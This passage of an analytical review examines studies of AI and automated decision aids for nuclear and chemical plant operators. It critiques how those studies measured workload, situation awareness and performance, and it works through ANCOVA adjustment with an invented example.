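An F1 of this size still allows many misses. With all 42 features, the best model had an average recall of 0.821 over the two classes. Its high precision means it probably mislabelled few of the common slots, so it must have missed about a third of the high-workload slots. A warning system would need to find more of the high-workload slots.

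The scores are also likely to be lower for controllers who aren't in the training data, because the researchers used ordinary cross-validation, with slots from the same people in both the training and test data. The best model, k-nearest neighbours, gives a new slot the most common label among the training slots most similar to it, and those will often come from the same person, perhaps from a few minutes earlier.

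Four of the seven features make this more worrying. They are the median size of each pupil and the average tilt of the head in two directions, which may change with workload but also differ between people whatever they are doing. Lemetti and colleagues suggest next testing the model on controllers whose data it was not trained on.

None of these controllers had automated advice, so the model learned what workload looks like when traffic increases and a person searches for conflicts. It would probably label the workload of a controller who has handed the search to software "low", and the label would be correct. Researchers would have to make the software miss a conflict to test whether that controller could still find it.

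## Nuclear plant operators: aids that identify the fault and the procedure

Nuclear plants have written procedures for most things that can go wrong, but finding the right one is often the hard part. While the reactor is running, operators choose among many abnormal operating procedures, each written for a particular kind of fault. Once the reactor has tripped, they switch to emergency operating procedures, which begin with a long series of checks. Researchers have built aids for both stages but have tested the best-documented ones only on students.

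### Finding the right procedure

*A Fault Diagnosis Support System for Identifying Abnormal Operating Procedures* (Hsieh, 2011), a master's thesis from Taiwan, presents software that compares the current symptoms with a matrix of abnormal events and their symptoms, then suggests the procedures that fit best. Before compiling the matrix, Hsieh watched how operators handled alarms and narrowed down the possible procedures, and interviewed operators and other nuclear specialists.

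Hsieh then compared the operators' usual way of diagnosing faults with using the software. With the software, decision time fell by about 25% and accuracy rose by about 18%. Participants also made significantly fewer errors of omission, and their workload was significantly lower on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. The 18% could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, so accuracy that started at 60%, for example, could have risen to about 71% or to 78%.

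Participants with the software were faster and more accurate, so they had clearly not given up on the task, but they could have got these results by simply accepting correct suggestions. The NASA-TLX score also includes people's rating of their own performance, so a tool that helps them succeed can lower the score somewhat even if they work just as hard.

### What a 95% cut in tasks counts

*Concept of an intelligent operator support system for initial emergency responses* (Kang and Lee, 2022) covers the period after a trip. It cites a risk analysis of a Korean plant in which human error accounts for 44% of the estimated frequency of core damage. In the first minutes of an emergency, operators follow the procedure in order and check devices one by one, although the automatic protection system has usually already taken most of the necessary actions.

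The Emergency Guidance Intelligent System (EGIS) checks the conditions in the emergency procedure all at once and applies the procedure's if-then rules. For example, it displays the instruction to stop the reactor coolant pumps only when at least one safety injection pump is running and the pressure in the cooling circuit is below 97 kg/cm². It also uses a model of how water, heat and electricity flow through the plant to work out what a failure will affect. If a pump that injects emergency water stops, the model traces the effects through to the cooling of the core. When the operator has finished the required actions, a neural network identifies the accident and a button on the screen opens the matching procedure.

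Kang and Lee ran four accidents on a simulator, each beginning with a 30 cm² break in the reactor's cooling circuit. They counted each device or instrument the operator would have to check on the screens as a "task".

| What else went wrong | Tasks in the existing procedure | Tasks with EGIS | What the operator still did with EGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71 | 0 | Read the diagnosis and opened the procedure |
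| The signal that starts emergency water injection failed | 71 | 3 | Started the signal by hand |
| One injection pump failed | 71 | 1 | Confirmed the failure and started another pump |
| The tank that supplies the injection pumps ran low | 71 | 0 | Found the cause of the warning and judged whether to act |

The number of tasks fell by 95.8% to 100%. But the comparison only counted steps in two designs, with no operators taking part, and did not measure workload.

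The simulator cuts off the tank when its level drops below 37.5%, and the researchers set the level to 38%. EGIS warned that core cooling was going to fail. The operator then had to open another window, find that the tank was the cause, and decide whether to deal with it immediately or dismiss the warning. This was probably the hardest judgement in any of the four accidents, but it counts as zero tasks. The existing procedure does not check the tank, so here the software gave the operator useful additional work.

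Counting tasks also treats all checks as equally demanding, though seeing that a pump is running may take two seconds and almost no thought. If software removes 70 such checks and leaves one difficult decision, the number of tasks falls by 99%, but the decision is as demanding as before.

Kang and Lee acknowledge that the 71 checks also help operators understand the overall state of the plant, so they consider it difficult to compare the two methods by the number of tasks alone.

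### Students using the emergency aid

Kang and Lee (2024), in *Insights from Human Performance Experiments Integrating Operator Support Systems in Emergency Situations*, then tested EGIS on 17 nuclear engineering students. Nine used paper procedures and eight used EGIS. The paper group took an average of 15 minutes 21 seconds to complete the initial response, and the EGIS group took 2 minutes 47 seconds. This 82% reduction was smaller than the reduction in the number of tasks.

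The students rated their workload on the Modified Cooper-Harper scale, where a series of yes-or-no questions leads to a score from 1 to 10. A score of 2 means low mental effort, and a score of 6 means that adequate performance takes the person's maximum effort. The average score was 5.8 with paper and 1.9 with EGIS. EGIS users also gave significantly better ratings on four of the six NASA-TLX aspects: mental demand, performance, effort and frustration. Gaze recordings showed no significant difference between the groups.

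Two of the nine paper users misdiagnosed the accident, and none of the eight EGIS users did. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives p = 0.47, so this difference could easily be chance. The workload difference is much harder to attribute to chance, but its cause is less clear. In 2022, Kang and Lee had planned to compare EGIS with the computerised procedures that newer Korean reactors already use. They used paper instead, so some of the improvement may come simply from having the procedure on a screen next to the plant data.

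On the SART questionnaire, EGIS users gave significantly better ratings for how variable the situation seemed and how well they could divide their attention. These ratings belong to SART's demand and supply parts, not its understanding part, so they may reflect only a lighter workload.

The students worried that EGIS could reduce their overall awareness of the situation. Kang and Lee respond that this may not matter much in the first minutes if the diagnosis is reliable, but becomes crucial in the longer phase that follows. The experiment did not test how students would cope with a wrong diagnosis, the situation in which automated advice did the most harm to air traffic controllers.

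Kang, Koo and Lee (2025), in *Development and Initial Evaluation of a Prototype Dynamic Emergency Operating Procedure System*, extended EGIS to the later phase and tested whether its parts have different effects. Seven graduate students handled a larger break of 60 cm². They worked with paper procedures, with a version of EGIS that only listed the required tasks, and with the full version, which also displayed the state of the plant's systems and safety functions.

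| Average of seven students | Paper | Task list only | Full EGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the tasks | 24 min 8 s | 13 min 16 s | 12 min 30 s |
| Workload (Modified Cooper-Harper) | 5.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 12.9 | 23.3 | 27.7 |
| Tested awareness (SACRI) | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Both versions of EGIS differed significantly from paper on the first three measures, but only the full version differed significantly on SACRI, which tests what people know.

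SACRI asked the students 12 questions about the plant, including whether particular readings were stable or drifting. The score, A′, is usually calculated as

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

where H is the share of drifting readings that the person recognised as drifting, and F is the share of stable readings that the person wrongly called drifting. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect answers give 1. Suppose that six of the twelve readings drift. Someone who gets four of the six right in each group scores 0.75, and someone who gets five right in each scores 0.90. The difference between paper and full EGIS is therefore worth about two or three more correct answers out of twelve.

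The task list alone accounted for most of the drop in workload. It also raised the SART score by 10 points, which would suggest that the students understood the plant much better, but their tested awareness did not improve significantly. The displays of the plant's state may have improved understanding, but with only seven students the experiment could not establish a difference between the two versions of EGIS.

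Kang and colleagues do not report the order in which the students used the three versions. If the paper version came first, practice with the simulator would explain part of the improvement.

### Showing several possible faults

EGIS gives the operator one diagnosis. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, argue that an AI diagnosis is useful only if an operator can interpret it, judge its credibility and act on it in time. They list several reasons to doubt such a diagnosis: the model may behave unpredictably in situations absent from its training data, a faulty instrument can mislead it, and models trained on simulator data may do worse with real plant data.

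Their design helps operators choose an abnormal operating procedure by presenting several candidate faults with confidence levels. For each fault, the operator can look up which readings led to the diagnosis and compare current values with the procedure's written entry conditions. The display also shows whether an instrument may be faulty and how much time remains before the reactor trips.

Under high workload, operators may settle on one explanation for strange readings and fail to consider others. A list of candidate diagnoses could guard against this known weakness by keeping the alternatives in view. But the operator has to read the list and weigh the candidates, which is the kind of work that EGIS removes. Cho and Lee's design shows most of this extra material only when the operator asks for it. At first the screen has only the alarm, the top diagnosis and whether the conditions for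 the procedure are met, and an operator in a hurry might never open the rest. Their paper does not test the design on operators, so its effect on workload is unknown.

### Automation that carries out the steps

With EGIS, the operator still carries out the recommended actions. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes two simulator experiments on automation that can carry out more of the actions itself. Participants acted as reactor operators in a three-person crew and followed emergency procedures.

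One experiment compared two levels of automation, "management by consent", in which the automation acts only if the operator approves, and "management by exception", in which it acts unless the operator stops it. Management by exception leaves the operator less to do, but it did not consistently reduce workload. Participants sometimes reported more workload and time pressure with it, particularly on the less complex tasks. They responded faster in some situations but not in others.

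This may be because automation that acts by default also sets the pace. Operators can take a moment to think before approving a step, but when the automation proceeds unless stopped, they have to notice a problem before it finishes. They probably have the least time to do this on simple steps.

Watkins and colleagues also found that people who expected automation to be perfect had higher workload and more variable performance. Brain and heart recordings showed some effects of automation level and task type that questionnaires missed, which the researchers take as a reason to use several kinds of measure. With only one measure, the same experiment could have led to a different conclusion.

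Watkins and colleagues cite another nuclear experiment, by Jou and colleagues in 2009, in which automating a reactor shutdown had the expected benefit of reducing both workload and human errors. A shutdown is a long, predictable sequence, so the operators may have had less reason to watch every step than people handling an emergency.

### Heart rates of professional crews

The EGIS test used students and relied mainly on ratings. Finnish researchers have recorded heart activity in professional operators during simulated accidents, but as part of ordinary training, not to test an aid. Their recordings can show whether heart measures follow strain in professional crews, which anyone using those measures to test an aid would need to know.

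Pakarinen and colleagues, in *Cardiac measures of nuclear power plant operator stress* (2018), recorded 20 operators during training in a full-scale simulator. The operators rated their stress from 0 to 10.

| Situation | Average stress rating | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation and rest after the scenarios | 1.8 to 2.2 | 75 to 80 beats a minute |
| Faulty sensor | 3.4 | 12% above baseline |
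| Fire | 4.2 | 23% above baseline |
| Leak of radioactive steam | 4.6 | 14% above baseline |

A rise of 23% is about 17 or 18 beats a minute, far more than the 4-beat difference between rest and busy periods that Fallahi and colleagues recorded among Iranian operators at work. Heart rate correlated with rated stress at 0.61, which means the two shared about 37% of their variation. Heart rate variability followed stress much less closely, with a correlation of −0.26 for RMSSD, or about 7% of the variation. Of the two serious accidents, the steam leak was rated more stressful, but the fire raised heart rate more.

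Operators in a full-scale simulator walk around, which raises heart rate as well. Heart rate and physical activity shared 22% of their variation, a correlation of about 0.47. The researchers considered this low enough to conclude that movement did not explain the link between heart rate and stress. A partial correlation, which removes the influence of a third variable, allows a rough check:

r = (r_HS − r_HM × r_SM) / √((1 − r_HM²)(1 − r_SM²))

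Here r_HS is the correlation between heart rate and stress, r_HM between heart rate and movement, and r_SM between stress and movement. If r_SM were 0.4, an illustrative value, the correlation between heart rate and stress would fall from 0.61 to 0.52.

These results are about stress, not workload. *Sensitivity of the Spatial Distribution of Fixations* describes a Pakarinen study of 22 operators whose heart measures agreed with their NASA-TLX ratings. The 2018 paper instead has 20 operators and a stress rating, so it does not support the claim that heart rate follows NASA-TLX workload in professional crews.

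In *The Psychological State Evaluation Method of a Main Control Room Operator*, 14 operators handled a small loss of coolant for about 20 minutes, rested, and then handled a large one, which was much more demanding. RMSSD and four other measures of heart rate variability differed significantly from their values at rest. These measures can therefore distinguish working from resting, but a measure used to judge an aid must also distinguish a harder emergency from an easier one.

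The Finnish work also suggests that an aid might help most with gathering information. In *Modeling the cardiac indices of stress and performance* (2019), heart and movement measures explained 64% of the variation in how well crews gathered information, as judged by an instructor, and 41% of the variation in how long they took. Crews with more cardiac signs of stress gathered information less well and took longer. Stress was only weakly related to their diagnoses, corrective actions, use of procedures and teamwork.

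EGIS takes over the work of gathering information by checking 71 devices at once. If stress makes it harder for crews to find information, this software should help stressed crews in particular. But failing to find the information they need could also cause crews' stress. *Promoting Operational Readiness of Control Room Crews Through Biosignal Measurements* (2021) describes a later project with 54 operators, designed to take account of each operator's role and how efficiently crews used procedures. The project's published results were preliminary.

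### Can students stand in for operators?

Students are cheaper and easier to recruit than licensed operators, so it matters whether the two groups respond alike. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report in the NRC series, reviews experiments with both college students and former operators. An experimenter played the supervisor and told participants aloud to check the state of a component, watch for a change in a reading or operate a control.

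Performance and workload showed similar trends in the two groups. Watching for a change was generally the most demanding of the three tasks. Watkins and colleagues conclude that novices can show workload levels similar to those of operators on skill-based tasks, which involve practised actions, and rule-based tasks, which involve applying known rules.

The agreement is partly due to the study's design. To make the job equally complex for both groups, the researchers gave the students a simulator with 43% fewer controls than the original, which the former operators used. The result therefore does not show that students and operators would have the same workload at the same panel. Similar trends are also weaker evidence of equal workload than similar values, because two groups can find the same task hardest and still differ greatly in how hard they find it.

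Hughes and colleagues later tested 48 former operators, 18 on a digital simulator and 30 on a full-size replica with conventional panels. They concluded that findings from digital simulators apply to conventional control rooms under certain conditions. However, the average age was 46 in the digital group and 55 in the conventional group. Heart rate variability falls with age, so a difference in that measure between the two simulators would be hard to interpret.

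None of these tasks required participants to diagnose a fault in the plant. The results are a reasonable guide to how students and operators follow a procedure, but the aids of Hsieh and of Kang and Lee also take over the diagnosis, where professional experience should make the most difference. The same limitation applies to the formaldehyde plant experiment, whose participants were also students.

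Kang and colleagues noticed that their students' performance with paper depended on how well they knew the simulator, and that it became more uniform with EGIS. They hope the system will also narrow the differences among licensed operators. But if it helps people most when they know the plant least, the average licensed operator will gain less than the average student. Licensed operators may also put more effort than students into checking the software's answer, because they can diagnose many faults themselves. Kang and colleagues call for experiments with professional operators.

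## The formaldehyde plant experiment: design, performance and what operators reported

An experiment at the Politecnico di Torino can separate the effect of an aid from that of moving the procedures from paper to a screen, which the EGIS experiments could not do. Two of its groups had the same procedures on the same screen, and one of them also had a box with suggestions from an AI system.

### The plant and the four groups

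The simulated plant makes 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour from methanol and air. A heater turns the liquid methanol from the storage tank into gas, which mixes with compressed air. The mixture enters the reactor at about 200 °C, and part of the methanol reacts to form formaldehyde. Heat exchangers cool the product to about 67 °C before water absorbs it. The plant has six sections and 80 alarms, including nuisance alarms.

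Participants sit in front of three screens. The middle one shows the whole plant, and the left one shows a detailed diagram of whichever section the participant opens. The right one is a support panel with the alarm list, trend graphs and, for some groups, procedures and AI suggestions.

Amazu and colleagues recruited 92 people, 56 men and 36 women, with an average age of 25. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and a few were doctoral students or professors. The researchers divided them into four groups:

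| Group | Alarms coloured by priority | Procedures | AI suggestion box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

Only the comparison between groups 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the AI. A comparison between groups 1 and 4 would also include the effects of coloured alarms and on-screen procedures. Below, "the AI group" means group 4 and "the comparison group" means group 3.

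The AI group could also use the full procedures, so the experiment measures the effect of offering people AI support, whether or not they used it.

All participants watched a five-minute video and then had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the process and procedures. After a break, they put on eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch and worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. They answered the SPAM questions during each scenario and filled in NASA-TLX and SART after it.

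### How the AI reaches a suggestion

The AI system has two parts, which Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, describe in detail. One is an influence diagram, a network that links the plant's readings, the actions open to the operator and the costs of possible outcomes. The researchers built it mainly from the physical equations of the process. The pressure in the methanol tank, for example, follows the gas law:

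P = (m / 0.028) × 8.314 × 298 / V

P is the pressure in pascals, m is the mass of nitrogen in the tank in kilograms, and V is the volume of the space above the liquid in cubic metres. The constants are the mass of a mole of nitrogen in kilograms, the gas constant and the temperature in kelvins.

With 1.145 kg of nitrogen per cubic metre, the pressure is about 101,300 pascals, which is in the diagram's safe range. If the nitrogen stops flowing and the pump removes enough methanol to enlarge the gas space by 5%, the pressure falls to about 96,500 pascals. In the diagram, an accident is certain below 96,800.

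To choose an action, the diagram calculates the expected utility of each one:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here a is an action, h a possible outcome, U the value of that outcome (negative if it is a cost) and P(h | e) its probability given the current readings e. The researchers put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. Suppose a tank failure costs the same and, using invented probabilities, has a 30% chance of happening if the operator does nothing and a 1% chance if the operator opens the nitrogen valve by hand. The expected cost is then $300,000 for doing nothing and $10,000 for opening the valve, so the diagram recommends opening it. The diagram covers the next ten minutes in one-minute steps.

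The diagram handles quantities as ranges, because finer divisions would make its probability tables too large to compute quickly. It can therefore recommend a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, but not an exact setting.

The other part of the system is a set of reinforcement-learning agents, which supply the exact number. These are neural networks that learned by trial and error in the simulator, earning a higher reward the closer they kept the process to its target. Each agent specialises in one kind of upset. It is hard to check how such a network arrives at its number, so the system shows the number only if it falls within the diagram's range. Otherwise the operator sees only the range.

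This check rules out extreme settings, but it depends on the diagram's diagnosis. The diagram also selects the agent, so if it identifies the wrong fault, both the range and the number may be wrong.

Scenario 1 is the nitrogen failure at the methanol tank. The automatic control is on and should keep the flow at just under 4 cubic metres an hour, but the measured flow is far lower. These two facts conflict in the diagram. Assuming that the control valve has failed removes the conflict, so the software adopts this as its diagnosis. It then compares the possible actions and finds that switching the valve to manual and setting a flow between 4 and 7 has the highest expected utility. The agent proposes 5.6, which is within that range.

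The box now shows the fault, a short list of steps and the number 5.6. The participant clicks a button to acknowledge the suggestion, switches the valve to manual and sets the flow. The standard procedure includes troubleshooting steps before the action and checks after it, while the AI's version has only the steps needed at that moment.

### Three scenarios in a fixed order

In scenario 2, the main nitrogen supply fails. The symptoms at first look the same as in scenario 1, so the AI attributes them to the automatic control and suggests manual operation. Ten seconds later, it detects that the flow has not risen and changes its diagnosis to a failure of the main supply. It then recommends switching to the backup system, which takes two minutes to start. Meanwhile, the participant has to reduce the pump's power so that less methanol leaves the tank and the pressure falls more slowly. The AI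 suggests a power setting and recommends returning the pump to automatic once the pressure has recovered.

The AI's first suggestion in this scenario is therefore wrong, although trying it helps identify the real fault. Participants have to notice that the advice has changed, and the acknowledgement button blinks to alert them. But Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several participants did not notice suggestions immediately and many forgot to acknowledge them.

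Scenario 3 is an alarm flood. A temperature controller between the heat exchangers and the absorber fails, and adjusting the cooling water by hand doesn't work. The participant has to call the supervisor, who sends somebody to fix the equipment on site. Until it is fixed, the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating by adjusting the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, while many other alarms go off.

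Everyone did the scenarios in this order, from the simplest to the most complex. The shared order doesn't bias the comparison between the AI group and the comparison group, but it makes changes from one scenario to the next hard to explain. By scenario 3, participants had more practice with the simulator and the AI, but they were also more tired, and the task was harder.

### Faster responses, similar outcomes

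Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 23 people in the comparison group with 25 in the AI group, although some analyses include fewer.

| Measure | AI group compared with the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Reaction and response times, scenarios 1 and 2 | Significantly faster |
| Reaction and response times, scenario 3 | No significant difference |
| NASA-TLX, overall score | No significant difference |
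| NASA-TLX, frustration | Significantly lower |
| NASA-TLX, the other five aspects | No significant difference |
| SART | No significant difference |
| SPAM, overall score | Significantly lower |

Reaction time ends when the participant switches the control to manual, and response time ends when they set the correct value. One would expect the AI to shorten both, since it names the control to use and the value to set. It can also identify a fault before the alarm sounds, so the AI group sometimes had a head start. A participant who gets the diagnosis a minute earlier can act sooner, even if checking it takes as much thought as working it out unaided.

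The researchers also graded overall performance by how quickly participants cleared the critical alarm. They called the fastest quarter "optimal", the next quarter "good" and everyone else "poor". The AI group did better in scenarios 1 and 2. These grades only rank participants against one another, so half would be graded "poor" even if everyone had saved the plant comfortably.

The final state of the plant is a better test of safety. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) classified the same two groups' runs by whether the plant ended up safe, shut down, with air in the methanol tank or with an overheated reactor. Averaged over the scenarios, these outcomes were nearly the same with and without the AI. The AI group recovered faster, set off fewer alarms and opened fewer section diagrams, but it did not clearly prevent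 more accidents.

In a real plant, a faster response could still prevent an accident that these scenarios did not include. It also leaves more time to correct a mistake.

### Rated workload

Mietkiewicz and colleagues state in their abstract that the system can "reduce cognitive workload", but the questionnaire results don't support this well. On NASA-TLX, the two groups did not differ significantly in mental demand or effort, the two aspects closest to mental workload, or in the overall score. The researchers base their claim on lower frustration and a lower heart rate, and the heart-rate difference was only borderline.

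Lower frustration benefits operators but does not necessarily mean less mental work. An operator searching a list of procedures while the pressure falls may be frustrated at not knowing what to do. A box that shows the answer removes this uncertainty, even if the operator then works just as hard to check the answer and carry it out.

The frustration result could also be chance. The researchers tested six aspects and the overall score, and if the AI had no effect at all, seven independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 30% of the time:

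1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30

The six ratings tend to rise and fall together, so the true probability is somewhat lower, but one significant result out of seven is still weak evidence.

Abbas and colleagues report that the AI group's average NASA-TLX score was lower than the comparison group's. This is consistent with the other results, since a difference in a sample can be too small to distinguish from chance. The results are best read as showing no reliable change in rated workload, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest one.

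EGIS reduced workload ratings far more than the system in Turin did. This may be because EGIS also replaced paper and took over dozens of checks, while the Turin system mainly identified one fault and shortened the procedure for it.

Ratings of the support tools tell a similar story. After each scenario, participants rated how helpful the procedures were, and Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI group and the comparison group in any scenario:

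| Average rating of the procedures | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 4.23 | 4.15 | 3.32 |
| AI group | 4.26 | 3.98 | 3.10 |

Both groups found the procedures less helpful in the alarm flood, and the comparison group's ratings fell by almost as much as the AI group's. Amazu and colleagues interpret the AI group's decline as a sign of growing reliance on the AI, but the comparison group had no AI to rely on.

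### Situation awareness

The groups did not differ significantly on SART, a self-rating of situation awareness, but the AI group did significantly worse on the SPAM questions, which also measure it.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the AI group relied too much on the system, while participants who worked through the full procedure took longer but understood the situation better. They recommend using such a system mainly when time is short. The explanation is plausible, and something similar happened when air traffic controllers relied on an aid that missed a conflict. But the SPAM comparison is flawed because the two groups did not get the same questions.

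Amazu and colleagues list the questions for scenarios 1 and 2 as follows, shortened slightly here:

| When | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| While handling the alarm | Which of these two alarms needs checking first, and why? | What is the AI decision support system about? |
| While planning what to do | Why did the low-pressure alarm go off, and what do you intend to do? | What was the suggestion about? Was it clear what you were expected to do and why? |
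| After acting | What do you think will change in the system now, and why? | The same question |

The comparison group's questions test what people know about the plant, while the AI group's first two questions test what they know about the AI's suggestion. A participant could fully understand the falling pressure and still explain poorly what the AI system is about, particularly after using the on-screen procedure instead, and another could repeat the suggestion without understanding the plant. Scores on these questions therefore can't show which group knew more about the plant.

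The question asked after acting was the only one both groups shared, and the AI group scored significantly lower on it. This is the best evidence in the experiment that AI support reduced awareness. To notice that a recommended action isn't working, an operator needs to be able to predict what the plant will do.

Even this result has other possible explanations. The researchers usually asked this question in the 12th minute. The AI group had acted sooner in scenarios 1 and 2, so the plant may already have been back to normal for some of them, leaving little to predict. The researchers who scored the answers could also see whether a participant had a suggestion box, and their expectations may have influenced the scores.

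The wording of the questions also complicates a finding within the AI group. Abbas and colleagues report that participants who acknowledged more of the AI's suggestions had higher SPAM scores. People who pay attention to the suggestions will naturally be better at answering questions about them, so the finding is only weak evidence against the idea that relying on the AI reduces awareness.

Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that the system increased situation awareness. But in their results the AI group had lower average scores on both SART and SPAM, and their discussion section also reports lower awareness. Both papers describe the same experiment, but someone who read only the abstracts would think that one experiment found a loss of awareness and another found a gain.

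### Where participants looked

The eye tracker can show whether participants used the AI. Abbas and colleagues combined recordings from 17 participants into heat maps, in which the brightest areas of the screen are those participants looked at most. During the critical alarm, the AI group looked mainly at the suggestion box, the suggested value and the control they needed to adjust, and less at the procedures.

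This suggests the AI replaced some searching and reading. But a heat map shows only where people looked, and a participant checking the AI's reasoning looks at the same box as one copying the number.

Individual heat maps varied widely. Some participants in the AI group looked only at the AI's steps, some also followed the suggested value closely, some used only the on-screen procedures, and others checked the AI against the procedures. The group average therefore combines people who hardly used the AI with people who depended on it.

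Abbas and colleagues compared six of these participants in pairs. The participant least familiar with the process industry, who rated their familiarity 1 out of 5, relied on the AI's steps. The most familiar participant, who rated theirs 4, used the procedures. That participant took longer, opened more section diagrams and failed the task, but gave the AI a higher trust rating than the AI user in the same pair did. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the participant believed following the AI would have worked better. If so, trust ratings given after a task partly reflect its outcome and are a poor guide to who relied on the AI during it.

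In another pair, the participant who used both the AI and the procedures had a higher workload and a longer recovery time than the one who followed the AI's steps and suggested value. This would be expected if checking the AI takes effort. These comparisons can only illustrate such a pattern, because they cover six people whom the researchers selected.

In the *Lessons Learnt* paper, Amazu and colleagues report that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow a procedure properly. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two contradicted each other. When they did, they became confused, did worse and stopped using the AI.

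The procedure and the AI can seem to conflict even when both are right. The procedure is a fixed list that begins with troubleshooting, while the AI skips troubleshooting and updates its steps as the plant changes. A participant still on step 2 of the procedure may see the AI recommend something from step 4. Nothing on the screen explained how the two fitted together, so the participant had to work this out. A clearer design might link each suggestion to the matching step in the procedure.

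Participants also rated how much additional work the AI caused, and some gave it high scores. Those who did tended to react faster and have fewer alarms, which Abbas and colleagues find contradictory. These participants may have used the AI more carefully. Reading each suggestion, acknowledging it and setting the exact value takes effort but also gets the plant under control sooner. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because the researchers examined many pairs of variables and don't report that this one survived a correction for multiple tests.

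### The alarm flood

AI support helped least in the alarm flood of scenario 3, where it should be most valuable because the operator has too much to read and too little time. The AI group was no longer significantly faster than the comparison group, and Abbas and colleagues also report that its accuracy fell and its reported workload rose.

The accuracy measure is a squared error, so lower values should be better, but the researchers treat higher values as better and have presumably reversed the scale. The settings also differed more from the AI's suggestions during the flood, and this separate measure points in the same direction.

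Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the change. In scenario 1, the participant sets the nitrogen flow once and then watches the pressure recover. In scenario 3, the reactor's temperature keeps changing, and the AI's suggested cooling temperature swings up and down to counteract it. The participant has to keep reading the latest suggestion and entering it by hand, and the best value may have changed by the time they finish.

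In this scenario, participants using the AI therefore no longer had to decide on a setting, but they had to copy one continually. Copying takes little thought but demands constant attention, which they also needed for the other alarms.

The supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but Amazu and colleagues found that all of them kept responding to other alarms as well. Correct AI advice about the reactor does not silence the other alarms, so an operator who wants to follow it still has to ignore them. The researchers therefore call for better alarm management as well as better advice.

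Scenario 3 does not show that AI support raises workload in every alarm flood. Abbas and colleagues compared the scenarios on plots without reporting a significance test for the rise in workload or the fall in accuracy. The flood always came last, so fatigue may have contributed to both.

Abbas and colleagues propose two options for when operators can't keep up with the AI's suggestions. Operators could handle the problem without the AI, or the AI could make the adjustments itself after the operator approves. The second option would remove the copying, since an automatic controller can change the cooling temperature continuously. It would also make the operator a supervisor of the automation, which creates the monitoring problems that Bainbridge described.

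The researchers trained a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved states from a sequence of observations, to decide when to offer such a takeover. Its inputs were plant readings, alarms and the participant's actions, all of which a control system already records. The model divided the third scenario into three kinds of state, one of which appeared only in runs where the participant failed, often well before the failure. Abbas and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.8%.

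The researchers identified the failure state by comparing the model's output with results they already knew, so they still need to show that the model can predict failures among new operators. A prediction of failure also doesn't identify the cause. An operator who is overloaded, one who has misunderstood the fault and one who has stopped paying attention may all be about to lose control of the plant, but they need different help.

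## The formaldehyde plant experiment: bodily measures and the covariate-adjusted comparison

The AI group and the comparison group rated their workload about the same, but the AI group had smaller pupils. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, compared four bodily measures in 41 of the participants, 20 from the comparison group and 21 from the AI group. The difference in pupil size was significant (p = 0.0029), but the differences in heart rate, skin temperature and electrodermal activity (EDA) were not. The researchers concluded that the AI support reduced cognitive load.

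That conclusion depends on how Mietkiewicz and colleagues handled differences between people. With about 20 people in each group, a few people with naturally large pupils can make the groups differ before the experiment begins. They therefore used analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which compares the groups after adjusting for each person's baseline.

### How ANCOVA adjusts for a baseline

Suppose researchers measure six people's pupils before and during an alarm, and three of the six have AI support. These figures are invented and tidier than real data.

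| Person | Baseline (mm) | During the alarm (mm) | Change (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, A | 3.2 | 3.40 | +0.20 |
| Without AI, B | 3.6 | 3.70 | +0.10 |
| Without AI, C | 4.0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| **Average without AI** | **3.6** | **3.70** | **+0.10** |
| With AI, D | 3.0 | 3.15 | +0.15 |
| With AI, E | 3.4 | 3.45 | +0.05 |
| With AI, F | 3.8 | 3.75 | −0.05 |
| **Average with AI** | **3.4** | **3.45** | **+0.05** |

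During the alarm, the pupils of people with AI are 0.25 mm smaller on average than those of people without it. But they were already 0.20 mm smaller before it, so a large part of the gap did not come from how people handled the alarm.

ANCOVA first estimates how well the baseline predicts the later value. In both groups here, a person whose baseline is 0.4 mm larger has a pupil 0.3 mm larger during the alarm, so the slope b is 0.75. ANCOVA then works out what each group's average would be if both groups had started from the same baseline, usually the average of everybody, which is 3.5 mm here:

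adjusted mean = group's mean − b × (group's baseline − overall baseline)

The adjusted pupil diameter is 3.70 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 3.625 mm without AI and 3.45 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 3.525 mm with AI. The adjusted difference is 0.10 mm, less than half the raw difference of 0.25 mm.

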